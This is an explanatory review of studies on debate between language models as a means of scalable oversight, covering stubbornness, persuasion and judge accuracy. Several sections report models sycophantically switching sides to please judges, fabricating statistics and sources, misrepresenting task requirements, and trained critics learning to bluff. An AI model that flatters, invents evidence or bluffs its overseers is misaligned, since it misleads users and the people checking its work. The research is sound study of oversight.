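Making the strong model less agreeable raised its influence by 9.55 points and the group's accuracy by 1.64 points. Making the weak models less agreeable cut accuracy by 2.42 points. Making the strong model more agreeable had the largest effect on accuracy, cutting it by 5.13 points. That left the group slightly less accurate than the strong model alone, which scored 62.3%.

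The 1.64-point gain is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002), but the 40 results behind it share the same questions and only two strong models, so they are not independent. The published averages also imply that accuracy on the algebra problems fell by about 0.4 points. Letting the strong model speak first worked slightly better than the prompt and required no persona.

Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash with a shorter prompt that named the trait and left the model to work out how to behave. When the strong model received this prompt, accuracy was 74.2%. This was the best result among the eight personality set-ups that used the shorter wording, but no better than the 74.4% that the same group of models reached with no personality prompt.

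### Why it matters who is stubborn

Stubbornness moves a group towards whoever is stubborn, whether or not that debater is right. Take ten invented disagreements in which the strong model is right six times, the weak models are right three times and neither is right once. Suppose for now that persistence alone decides who prevails. If the strong model prevails in a share s of the disagreements, the expected number of right answers is

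6s + 3(1 − s) = 3 + 3s

When the strong model prevails 60% of the time, the group gets 4.8 answers right on average. The average rises to 5.1 if the strong model is more stubborn and prevails 70% of the time, and falls to 4.5 if the weak models are more stubborn and cut that to 50%. If both sides were right equally often, stubbornness would change who prevailed but not the average.

The published results fit this reasoning, since stubbornness helped more when the stubborn model was better. Of the two strong models, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0% alone and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 52.6%. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the low-agreeableness prompt raised each model's influence by about 11 points on average, but accuracy rose by 2.4 points in the groups with Gemini 3 Flash and only 1.0 in those with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On SuperGPQA, the gains were 6.3 and 1.1 points respectively. The exact sizes are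 uncertain because there were only five groups for each strong model.

Giving the strong model more influence did not always improve accuracy. When Xu and colleagues made the strong model less agreeable and the weak models more agreeable, the strong model's influence rose from 68.4% to 71.4%, but accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. The formula above can't explain this drop because it assumes that an argument's merits never affect who prevails.

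In a useful debate, a debater should win more often when it is right. Suppose the strong model wins seven of the ten disagreements: five of the six where it is right, one of the three where the weak models are right, and the one where nobody is. The weak models win the other three and are right in two of them, so the group gets seven answers right. If the weak models become more accommodating and concede one of the two questions they had right, the strong model wins eight disagreements, but the group gets only six answers right.

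Xu and colleagues conclude that the strong model needs enough resistance to be heard but shouldn't suppress useful contributions from the weak ones. The drop that supports this is under one point, and they don't report a significance test for it. High influence isn't harmful in itself, since accuracy and the strong model's influence were both highest when that model spoke first. The problem with very agreeable weak models is probably that they stop objecting when they are right.

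The weak models seem to contribute something, because even the unprompted group with the strong model last beat the strong model alone by about four points. But some of that gain could have come from the strong model having four turns to reconsider each answer. Xu and colleagues did not compare the groups against a strong model that reconsidered its answers on its own.

### Confident wording did not help

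Xu and colleagues also tested extraversion, which is closer to the emphatic style of the critics in the training experiments. They prompted a model to present its reasoning either confidently and assertively (high extraversion) or in a reserved and cautious style (low extraversion). High extraversion generally produced longer justifications, but neither prompt gave a debater more influence.

Giving the strong model the assertive prompt reduced its influence by 3.0 points, and giving it the cautious prompt reduced it by 4.1. Accuracy fell by more than two points in both cases. When the weak models received either prompt, the strong model's influence rose by about 3.9 points. Both extraversion prompts therefore reduced the influence of whichever side received them. This may be because both prompts described how to announce a change of answer, which could have encouraged the models to change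 their answers.

Another possibility is that any personality prompt reduces a debater's influence. Xu and colleagues could not check this because they did not test the personality template with every trait set to neutral. If the template itself causes a loss of three or four points, the effect of low agreeableness is larger than the 9.55 points they measured, and the loss from high agreeableness is smaller than the measured 11.07.

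### Overturning a wrong majority

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, studied how often a lone debater with the right answer changes the others' minds. Teams of three or four models solved logic puzzles by working out from characters' statements who was a knight (always tells the truth), a knave (always lies) or a spy (may do either). Each model first assigned all the roles alone. The team then debated one character at a time, and each model could revise its answer after hearing the arguments.

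Models that began in a correct majority kept the right answer more than 97% of the time. When they began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time in one of its teams.

Changes from a wrong majority to the right answer were fairly rare, but they had the strongest positive association with a team's final accuracy, especially on harder puzzles. This makes sense because a team can improve on its majority's answer only when that answer is wrong.

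A dissenter can overturn a wrong majority only if it keeps arguing and the majority is open to changing its answer. Refusing to yield helps only with the first condition. In Xu and colleagues' groups, if two weak models start with the same wrong answer and both resist changing it, they outvote the strong model however good its argument is. That may be why less agreeable weak models did so much damage.

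Wu and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the soundness of the arguments. Models that followed sound arguments, whether their own or someone else's, ended up right more than 90% of the time, compared with under 55% for most models that did not. This suggests that a debater should respond to reasons rather than resist everything, although the finding depends on a single LLM judge's ratings.

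Teams also finished with higher accuracy when their members initially disagreed so much that there was no majority. Early disagreement may have helped, but some of the benefit could have come from a supervisor, such as GPT-5, that decided any role on which the team reached no consensus.

### Personality in moral debates

When a moral question has no agreed answer, researchers can measure who gives way but not whether the group becomes more accurate. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) had models debate 131 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing ones on which human readers were evenly split. The debaters' personas varied in age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Two debaters who had reached different judgments took turns for up to five rounds, rating who was more to blame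 after each turn and stopping early if their ratings converged.

Which personalities did better depends on the measure. Debaters low in agreeableness or openness reached agreement less often than highly agreeable and open ones, but they were harder to persuade, and when they did agree, it was more often on their original answer. Authoritarian personas took longer to reach agreement than libertarian ones and succeeded less often.

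The measure of how often a debater keeps its answer counts only debates that ended in agreement, so it can make a disagreeable debater look more persuasive than it is. In a hypothetical set of 100 debates each, a disagreeable debater reaches agreement in 50 and gets its way in 30 of those, while an agreeable one reaches agreement in 80 and gets its way in 36. The disagreeable debater has the higher success rate, 60% against 45%, but it has persuaded fewer opponents.

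An LLM judge rated each turn for appeals to emotion, credibility and logic, and all three generally weakened over the course of the debates. Emotional appeals fell the most and logical ones the least, so the debates did not become more heated. Some of the decline may reflect agreement rather than a calmer way of arguing, because debaters who adopted their opponent's view were then asked to explain why they agreed, which takes less persuasion than defending a position.

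Reversing the speaking order did not significantly change how often these debaters reached agreement. This seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' result, possibly because both debaters here had made a judgment alone before the debate began. The models in Xu and colleagues' groups also answered alone, but those answers were used only for measurement, not in the debate. Having every model state its own answer before reading the others' might reduce the first speaker's advantage, though neither study tested this.

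### When stubbornness prevents agreement

Stubbornness can also leave everyone worse off when any shared answer is better than none. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) placed 36 copies of a model in a network where each saw only its neighbours' choices and had to pick red or blue. Each copy earned £0.20 if they all chose its preferred colour, £0.15 if they all chose the other, and nothing if they failed to agree within 50 rounds. A copy that held out for its preferred colour therefore risked losing £0.15 to gain an extra £0.05.

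Jones and colleagues counted a move as stubborn if the model chose a different colour from most of its neighbours. Games with more stubborn moves per round were less likely to end in agreement (correlation −0.44). ChatGPT 5.6-sol made far fewer stubborn moves than six openly available models. It reached agreement in 129 of 180 games, compared with 165 of 2,160 for the open models, although they played under a wider range of conditions.

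The correlation follows partly from the definition, because unanimous agreement is impossible while any model chooses a different colour from its neighbours. Following the majority didn't guarantee agreement. Some networks settled into separate red and blue clusters, where almost every model matched its neighbours and had little reason to change. Jones and colleagues note that a stubborn move can help break such a deadlock.

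A well-connected minority did not win over the rest of the network. When the five best-connected models preferred red and the other 31 preferred blue, the open models reached agreement in 26 of 180 games, always on blue. The five had a small financial reason to hold out, but were not instructed to resist changing their choice.

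## Does competition make debaters less honest?

Models in competitive debates make more claims that contradict the evidence than models told to cooperate. But competition may not be the cause, because a model will abandon its own view to please a judge even when it has no opponent, and it will invent statistics if the prompt allows it.

### Arguing a side, lying and fabricating

A debater that defends a false answer isn't necessarily lying. Suppose researchers tell the proposer to defend £56 as the price of the jacket, and tell the judge that they assigned the sides. The proposer could defend that price in three ways.

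| | What the proposer writes | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing the assigned side | "Some shops add their discounts together. On that reading, the price is £56." | Yes, if some shops do. The judge knows that the proposer didn't choose its side. |
| Asserting what it would deny elsewhere | "10% of £64 is £8, so the price is £56." | No, if the same model answers £6.40 when asked outside the debate. |
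| Fabricating evidence | "The shop's published terms say that discounts add up." | No. The proposer has never seen any such terms. |

Fabrication differs from an ordinary lie because the model may have no view about the shop's terms. It is still dishonest, because the proposer presents a guess as something it has read. Telling the judge about the assigned sides excuses only the behavior in the first row, since a judge who expects one-sided arguments still relies on the debaters' sums and sources.

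Most debate experiments use questions with known answers and treat the debater defending the wrong answer as the liar. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, object that a debater lies only if it believes its claim is false. The distinction matters because the case for debate assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. A debater that sincerely believed a wrong answer might defend it as well as its opponent defended the right one.

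### Measuring what a debater believes

Carro and colleagues collected 300 questions without an agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project after learning that the military will probably use it for mass destruction. The researchers asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to take a clear stance on each question five times, and treated the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145.

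They also measured how much each model's answers varied when they repeated the same question:

entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the share of the model's replies that gave a particular answer. The entropy is 0 if every reply is the same, 0.45 if five out of six match, and about 1.10 if three kinds of reply are equally common. GPT-4o averaged 0.012 and never scored above 0.45, which implies that one of its six replies differed from the rest on about four of the 145 questions and that all six matched on the others.

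The models were therefore very consistent, but Carro and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is a fairly weak test of belief. A model may simply have learned which answer people approve of. Many of the questions, such as whether a judge should take a bribe or whether a personal trainer should claim false qualifications, have an obvious answer. On those questions, "arguing against its beliefs" means defending corruption or fraud, which would be hard for anyone.

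### What the debaters did with their beliefs

The researchers first tested whether a model would keep its view when the judge was likely to reject it. They asked each model to choose a side to defend, and described a judge whose character conflicted with the model's stance. In one example, the model put duty ahead of retribution, so the researchers described a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The models switched sides much more often with this description than without it (p < 0.0001).

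The models also switched from their own views in consultancy, where they had no opponent, so competition isn't necessary for switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy than in debates, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates. Carro and colleagues call the switching sycophantic, but a model that has been told to win and picks the easier side hasn't yet said anything false.

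In sequential debates, where the second debater reads the first one's latest argument before replying, the judge favoured the second debater in five of the six model pairings. The researchers also ran simultaneous debates, in which neither debater has this advantage.

The third finding is that all four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. The researchers measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess:

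chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

In the simultaneous debates, o3 had a rating of 110.7 and Gemini had −88.3, which predicts that o3 would beat Gemini 76% of the time. Every model had a higher rating in debates where it defended its own view than in debates where it argued against that view. Consultants also won more often when they argued for what they believed.

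The fourth finding seems to contradict the third. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides of a question. It usually rated the argument against the model's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). Models also attacked their opponent slightly more when they argued against their beliefs. GPT-5-chat judged that argument to be the more attacking one in about 54% of pairs. "Attacking" here means disputing the other side's argument, which a debater can do politely.

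### Beliefs or popular positions?

The persuasion result may have little to do with sincerity, because the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually preferred the same position whoever defended it. In the simultaneous debates, its verdicts on a given question agreed 84.5% of the time on average. Carro and colleagues infer that it relied heavily on its prior beliefs.

Suppose the judge and all the debaters think an official should refuse a bribe, and the judge picks refusal 85% of the time regardless of what the debaters write. Every debater then wins 85% of its debates when it argues for its belief and 15% when it argues against it, even though sincerity has no effect. The researchers had each debater argue both sides, which makes comparisons between models fair but doesn't solve this problem, because the debaters' beliefs may still match the judge's.

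The judge personas could have added to the effect. Debaters were prompted to convince a judge with a particular persona, such as a vindictive one, but the model that gave the verdict had no persona and was prompted to be objective. A debater that switched sides to suit the imaginary judge may have written an argument poorly suited to the actual judge.

A better comparison would use questions on which two debaters disagree. If one believes that the scientist should quit and the other doesn't, both can argue for quitting against the same opponent, and any difference in their success can't come from the position. It could still come from general skill, so both debaters would also need to argue against quitting.

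Carro and colleagues tentatively explain the higher quality ratings by analogy with human lying. Lying takes mental effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, which readers may mistake for better ones. They say it is unclear whether this applies to AI systems, and there are simpler explanations.

Length is one possible explanation for why GPT-5-chat preferred arguments against a model's beliefs. The limit was about 200 words per turn, but the researchers don't report how much the debaters wrote. If the arguments against a model's beliefs were longer, GPT-5-chat may have preferred longer text, as some LLM judges did in Soumik's tests. The data are public, so a word count could test this.

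Arguments for unpopular positions may also be more elaborate because those positions need more explaining. Someone who defends taking a bribe has to supply reasons and examples, while someone who opposes it can rely on what the reader already thinks. The defense would therefore be more elaborate even if the debater believed every word.

The effort explanation fits language models poorly. A model that answers directly does about the same amount of computation for each token, whether or not the text matches its usual answer. Of the four models, only o3 reasons at length before answering by default, but all four models' arguments were rated higher for clarity and relevance when they argued against their beliefs.

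The third and fourth findings don't really conflict either, because one model judged which position was right and a different model judged which argument was clearer. A reader can find a defence of bribery clear and well supported and still reject it. Nobody checked whether the additional evidence was true, so the higher scores for evidence could reflect made-up evidence.

### When messages carry no information

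In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to distrust competitive debaters. They compare competitive debate to a cheap-talk game, a model that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. In this game, one player sends messages to another who may want a different outcome, and sending a message does not itself reduce the sender's payoff.

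The argument runs as follows, with invented numbers:

1. The judge reads both debaters' first answers and thinks that the proposer's answer is as likely to be wrong as right, so the odds are 1 to 1.
2. The judge updates those odds after a message from the critic: new odds = old odds × (chance of this message if the answer is wrong ÷ chance of it if the answer is right). If the critic attacks 90% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, an attack multiplies the odds by 3. The judge now thinks there is a 75% chance that the answer is wrong.
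3. The critic gains whenever the judge rejects the answer, so it has a reason to attack right answers too. If it attacks every answer, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.
4. The judge therefore does best to ignore the critic. Once the judge ignores it, nothing that the critic writes can affect its reward, so it has no reason to become more informative.

Game theorists call this last situation a babbling equilibrium. A perfectly rational judge can always ignore the debate, so at worst it does as well as it would have done without one.

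This result shows only that competition doesn't guarantee informative debaters. Other equilibria exist in which debaters are informative, and Chen and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which competitive debate helped judges. The theory also can't explain why a judge would become less accurate after a debate, because it assumes that the judge weighs every message perfectly, which no real judge does.

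Debate isn't always cheap talk, because a judge can check some claims directly. If the proposer says that 10% of £64 is £8, a judge who can do the calculation can reject that answer without trusting either debater. The cheap-talk argument is stronger for claims the judge cannot check, such as a description of a source that only the debaters have read.

Chen and colleagues' theory ranks collaborative debate first, consensus-seeking debate second and competitive debate last. In collaborative debate, each debater tries to tell the judge something new and true. In consensus-seeking debate, the models try to agree, which can remove disagreements the judge needed to hear. But the theory uses the worst equilibrium for competitive debate and the best one for the other two, and it assumes that collaborative debaters want to be informative. The ranking follows largely from those choices, so the experiments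 are stronger evidence than the theory.

### Finding errors by competing or cooperating

The main experiments used RealMistake, a set of GPT-4 answers, about 62% of which contain an error. GPT-4 had been asked to write a mathematics problem, check a claim against evidence or judge whether a question was answerable, and the models had to decide whether its answer met all the requirements.

The debaters could have corrected some of each other's mistakes, because different models tend to make different ones. A pair that reached the right verdict whenever either model started with it would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than its better member.

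Chen and colleagues scored each method by F2, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that really contain an error) and recall (the share of all errors that the method flags) and gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

These are averages over ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first model in each pair was also the judge.

| Debaters | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
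|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate did much worse than one model alone, and collaborative debate did a little better, except when GPT-4o mini was paired with the weaker Mistral. The competitive score also depended heavily on the judge. In one test, changing the judge moved the competitive score by about 23 points and the collaborative score by less than 0.1.

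F2 exaggerates the difference, however. A method that flagged every answer as wrong would have a precision of 62% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F2 of about 89, higher than any score in the table. Competitive debates lose a lot of points because one debater always argues that there is no error, and the judge often believes that debater.

Competition can reduce ordinary accuracy much less than it reduces F2 scores. In a single run on the mathematics task with GPT-4o mini and Llama, the competitive pair's F2 score was 25 points lower than the collaborative pair's, but the published scores imply that its accuracy was only 8 points lower, at about 58% compared with 66%. They also imply that the collaborative pair flagged 135 of 140 answers, although only 87 contained errors. Flagging every answer would have been right 62% of the time.

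The transcripts offer more direct evidence about honesty. Chen and colleagues found that competitive debaters often misrepresented what the task required and used overconfident language, such as calling an answer "fundamentally flawed". Consensus-seeking debaters mostly repeated each other. Collaborative debaters did less of all three, though they were still sometimes overconfident. An independent rater also checked individual claims in debates where the models initially disagreed. Competitive debaters had the highest share of claims contradicted by the evidence, and collaborative debaters had the highest share supported by it.

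Chen and colleagues call the misrepresented requirements "fake evidence", but a model can misrepresent a requirement by mistake. They didn't ask the debaters about the same requirements outside the debate, so the results show that competitive debaters were less accurate, but not that they lied.

### A new incentive or a new prompt?

Chen and colleagues changed only the debaters' instructions, though they describe collaborative debate as a change of incentives. No debater received a reward or any training for the experiment. In the collaborative prompt, they still assigned each debater an answer to defend, but also told it to look for decisive errors on both sides, accept the opponent's valid points, quote the text, state its confidence, name one way its own argument might fail, and use a scholarly tone. They tested these instructions together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect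 of any one of them.

Removing the checked quotations, the stated confidence and the self-criticism together lowered the average F2 only from 86.2 to 85.6, with Llama as judge and GPT-4o mini as the other debater. Most of the advantage must come from the rest of the set-up, such as the shared goal, the instruction to accept valid points or the tone.

The two kinds of debate also differed in how often a model had to argue against its own answer. The collaborative method skips the debate if both models give the same first answer, so each debater defends its first answer. The competitive method always holds a debate. The pairs initially disagreed on roughly 25% to 40% of the answers, so in most competitive debates, one model had to defend a verdict that neither had given, with little honest evidence to use.

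To test whether forced disagreement explained the harm, Chen and colleagues also skipped unnecessary debates in the competitive setting. Scores improved, but for every pair they stayed below those of collaborative debate, even when the collaborative pairs debated every answer. Forced disagreement therefore explains only part of the harm.

The harm from competition also seems to grow with more debate. On school-level word problems, two small models in competitive debate were right 88.4% of the time with a budget of 4 model calls per problem and 56.4% with 16. The same models in collaborative debate stayed at about 90%.

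Prompting models to be honest may be enough when developers use them without further training. It is less reassuring when developers train models to debate, because Google DeepMind's critics learned to bluff despite being instructed to be honest. Chen and colleagues suggest rewarding debaters for how much they tell the judge about the right answer, rather than for persuading the judge, but measuring that directly would require an answer key.

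### Does invented evidence persuade people?

If made-up evidence were much more persuasive than real evidence, any reward for persuasion would encourage fabrication. Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, tested this with 33 people, who each had four debates with GPT-4o mini and read two written arguments. The topics were ones on which people seldom have fixed views, such as space tourism. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a seven-point scale before and after, and the model argued against their initial view, or took a randomly assigned side if they were neutral.

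In one kind of debate, the model was instructed to use realistic statistics with sources, and allowed to fabricate them if no real ones existed. In another, the model received the person's age, job, personality scores and other details. The "mixed" version combined the two. One copy of the model suggested how to appeal to the person, a second proposed statistics and a third wrote the reply.

| What the participant read | Chance of moving towards the model's or writer's side |
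|---|---|
| A person's written argument | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini's written argument | 46% |
| Debate with no special instructions | 43% |
| Debate with permission to fabricate statistics | 44% |
| Debate with personal details | 34% |
| Mixed debate | 51% |

Permission to fabricate added less than one percentage point to an ordinary debate. The mixed version did better, but each figure has a margin of error of about 17 points, so even the gap between 32% and 51% could be chance. The mixed version also used three copies of the model to plan each reply, and Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this planning from the effect of the false statistics.

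Timm and colleagues found it easy to make GPT-4o mini produce realistic but false statistics with sources. In one mixed debate, the second copy claimed that a survey by a "Digital Safety Institute" had found that 62% of social media users thought moderation led to healthier discussion. The reply shown to the participant kept the 62% but attributed it only to "a study", which is even harder to check.

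Some invented figures were also badly chosen. When a participant supported rules requiring companies to disclose their effect on the climate, the model cited the cost to the companies, which was unlikely to impress someone who wanted the rules. This may be one reason fabrication added so little on its own.

Timm and colleagues built on work by Durmus and colleagues, in which the most persuasive model-written arguments came from a prompt that allowed invented facts and sources. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. A milder danger, then, is that a debater trained to persuade might learn to add claims without checking them, even with no intention to deceive. None of these results shows that competition causes fabrication, because a model with no opponent could use the same tactics.

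### Real sources for false claims

The debaters in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* seem to have behaved better, since they argued mainly from evidence. Two copies of GPT-4o defended opposite sides of claims about Covid-19. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then identified the tactics in each transcript, and the researchers counted a tactic only if both models found it.

Debaters used conflicting evidence, such as findings that contradicted the other side's claim, in 67% of cases, compared with 43% to 56% for consultants. They also pointed out fallacies or inconsistencies in 7% to 8% of cases, compared with 0% to 3% for consultants. Debaters rarely told stories, tried to build rapport or appealed to empathy. Having an opponent therefore seems to have made GPT-4o argue more from evidence, which is the opposite of what the RealMistake experiments might suggest.

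The difference is probably due largely to the material the debaters had. The researchers searched the web for each Covid claim and gave the debaters both reliable sources and misinformation, so a debater on the false side could cite a real page that supported it without having to invent one. Timm and colleagues' model had no sources and was explicitly allowed to make them up. In the RealMistake experiments, the debaters argued about a short text and its requirements, so a debater on the wrong side could often find support only by misreading them.

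A debater can also argue from evidence dishonestly. The list of tactics doesn't show whether the evidence was accurate or whether the debater would have accepted it outside the debate. GPT-4o wrote some of the source text itself when it expanded the search results into longer passages. The human judges saw the citations but not the sources, so they couldn't tell whether a carefully summarized source was a medical study or a hoax.

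Collaborative debaters in Chen and colleagues' experiments had to quote the text, and a program marked whether each quotation matched it exactly. This check would catch an invented source, but it would pass a sentence copied accurately from a page of misinformation.

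## Does an opponent help the judge find the truth?

An opponent often helps people judge answers more accurately, but helps model judges only under certain conditions. The benefit seems to come from objections that the judge can check. It is much less clear whether a more forceful opponent helps more.

### Why a lie should be harder to defend

When Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, they assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. The jacket example shows why that might be true. A proposer who defends £56 has to answer the critic's point that the second discount applies to £64, and each new lie gives the critic something else to refute, whereas a proposer who defends £57.60 can answer every objection truthfully. The judge only has to settle the step on which the debaters disagree, not solve the whole problem.

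As in debate training, the proposer has an incentive to give right answers as long as the judge rejects wrong answers more often than right ones, but the verdicts can still be unreliable. Suppose that with calm critics the judge rejects 90% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If half of the answers are right, its verdicts are correct 85% of the time. If scornful critics raise those rejection rates to 95% and 70%, the judge is still more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, but its verdicts are correct only 62.5% of the time.

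The argument needs other conditions too. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments (persuasive ones too complicated for the judge to evaluate), and guarantees that training explores enough strategies. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) adds the assumption that the debaters really oppose each other.

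| Condition | What happens without it | Does a judge who reacts to tone break it? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can check the disputed step | The judge has to guess or trust a debater | Yes, if the judge reacts to the tone and skips the check |
| The judge has no consistent bias | Debaters learn to exploit the bias | Yes, because a preference for a certain tone is such a bias |
| Training finds the best honest arguments | A well-practised liar beats an unpractised honest debater | Possibly, because scorn may be easier to learn than finding real flaws |
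| The honest debater can explain the flaw simply | A complicated lie survives | No, though a long refutation may sound weak beside a confident lie |
| The debaters oppose each other | Nobody mentions the flaw | No |

Irving has since described debate as a shortcut through an enormous tree of checks. In principle someone could evaluate every branch, but in a debate the debaters choose which branch to follow. If people are consistently biased, even evaluating the full tree could give an unsafe result, and debate has the same problem. Irving thinks some debate rules may withstand some kinds of bias, but still regards bias as a big unsolved issue.

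### Early successes with hidden text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provided some of the most encouraging early evidence. The researchers used difficult comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters could read and quote from the story, but the judge could not read it. A program marked whether each quotation matched the text, and the researchers told the judge to trust only quotations that matched.

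| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The consultants argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Both formats gave the judge at most 900 words over three rounds, so debate's advantage didn't come from supplying more text. People who judged debates were about as accurate as people in an earlier study who had read the stories (89%). But Khan and colleagues kept only the clearest questions, and readers would probably have scored above 89% on those.

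Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N versions of an argument and another model picks the one it predicts the judge will find most convincing. The researchers applied this and a similar method to four models, which gave them 20 debaters of varying skill. Debaters won more often when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. Judges were therefore more accurate when both debaters were persuasive. In consultancy, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

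An opponent can make a debater's persuasive skill useful to the judge, because one way to persuade is to expose a false claim. But hiding the story from the judge and marking verified quotations probably helped too. A debater on the wrong side couldn't get an invented quotation verified, while the honest debater could often find a real one that settled the question. Khan and colleagues measured how often arguments won, not how hostile they were, so the result doesn't show that aggressive debaters help judges.

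Other findings suggest a weaker link between debaters' skill and judges' accuracy. *NYU Debate Training Update*, a preliminary report, also found that a fixed judge became more accurate as the debaters improved, but the same happened in comparison set-ups that lacked debate's distinctive features. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, results on questions from the TruthfulQA test improved with the judge's general ability but not with the debaters'.

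### When the judge can see everything

When debaters can read a text hidden from the judge, they can easily help by showing the judge evidence it lacks. This is a poor match for many future uses of debate, where the judge may have all the material and still be unable to evaluate it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work too difficult or extensive for people to check directly. Without hidden text, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the limits of debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

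Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps such a judge. A proposer wrote a program for a competition problem or solved an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which requires inferring a rule from a few coloured grids and applying it to a new one. A critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy |
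|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points (not significant) |

These are gains in macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for identifying right answers and one for identifying wrong ones. Each score is

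F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right and a judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 60%, but its F1 scores are 0.75 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.375. Macro-F1 is especially low for judges that accept nearly everything, and consultancy encourages judges to do that, so the gains in ordinary accuracy may be smaller. The first gain in the table also fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt.

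Where debate helped, the critic mainly made judges less likely to accept wrong answers. That rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected right answers about as often as before. More advocacy didn't have the same effect. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant who argued independently did not close the gap to debate.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims instead of summarising them. In the three successful pairings, judges worked through the problem themselves in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, apparently because it relied on what the critic told it.

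The two conditions always occurred together in these five pairings, so the data can't show whether either alone would be enough. The pairings that met them also used the more capable models. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and its errors were mostly failures to object, so an aggressive critic would be a harder test. In the successful pairings, judges' accuracy was within 3 points of their critics', so a critic that attacked right answers might well mislead them. A judge that only summarises the critic seems to be at even greater risk, because it can't independently check whether a confident claim is a lie.

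### Adding a critic and making it stronger

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried to separate the effect of having a critic from the effect of making that critic more persuasive. Its team used best-of-N sampling as a cheap substitute for debate training. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, gave the probability that each solution was correct after reading a critique. The team then calculated which solution a proposer would submit if it sampled n of them and kept the one the judge liked best:

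chance of choosing the solution ranked r = (r ÷ 50)^n − ((r − 1) ÷ 50)^n

Here r is 50 for the solution the judge rates highest and 1 for the one it rates lowest. With n = 1, every solution has a 2% chance of being chosen. With n = 10, the top-rated solution has a chance of 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. A larger n therefore selects more strongly for solutions the judge rates highly. The team could select critiques in the same way, choosing whichever one most lowered the judge's rating of the solution.

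Without a critic, choosing the programs the judge liked best made the proposer win more often but answer less accurately. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the loss of accuracy. Choosing the most damaging critiques made essentially no further difference, on average, to the proposer's accuracy on programs, puzzles or formal mathematical proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped with programs and puzzles but hurt with proofs. Part of the benefit of debate could have come from the extra text, so the team also let a lone proposer think at greater length. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but not on proofs.

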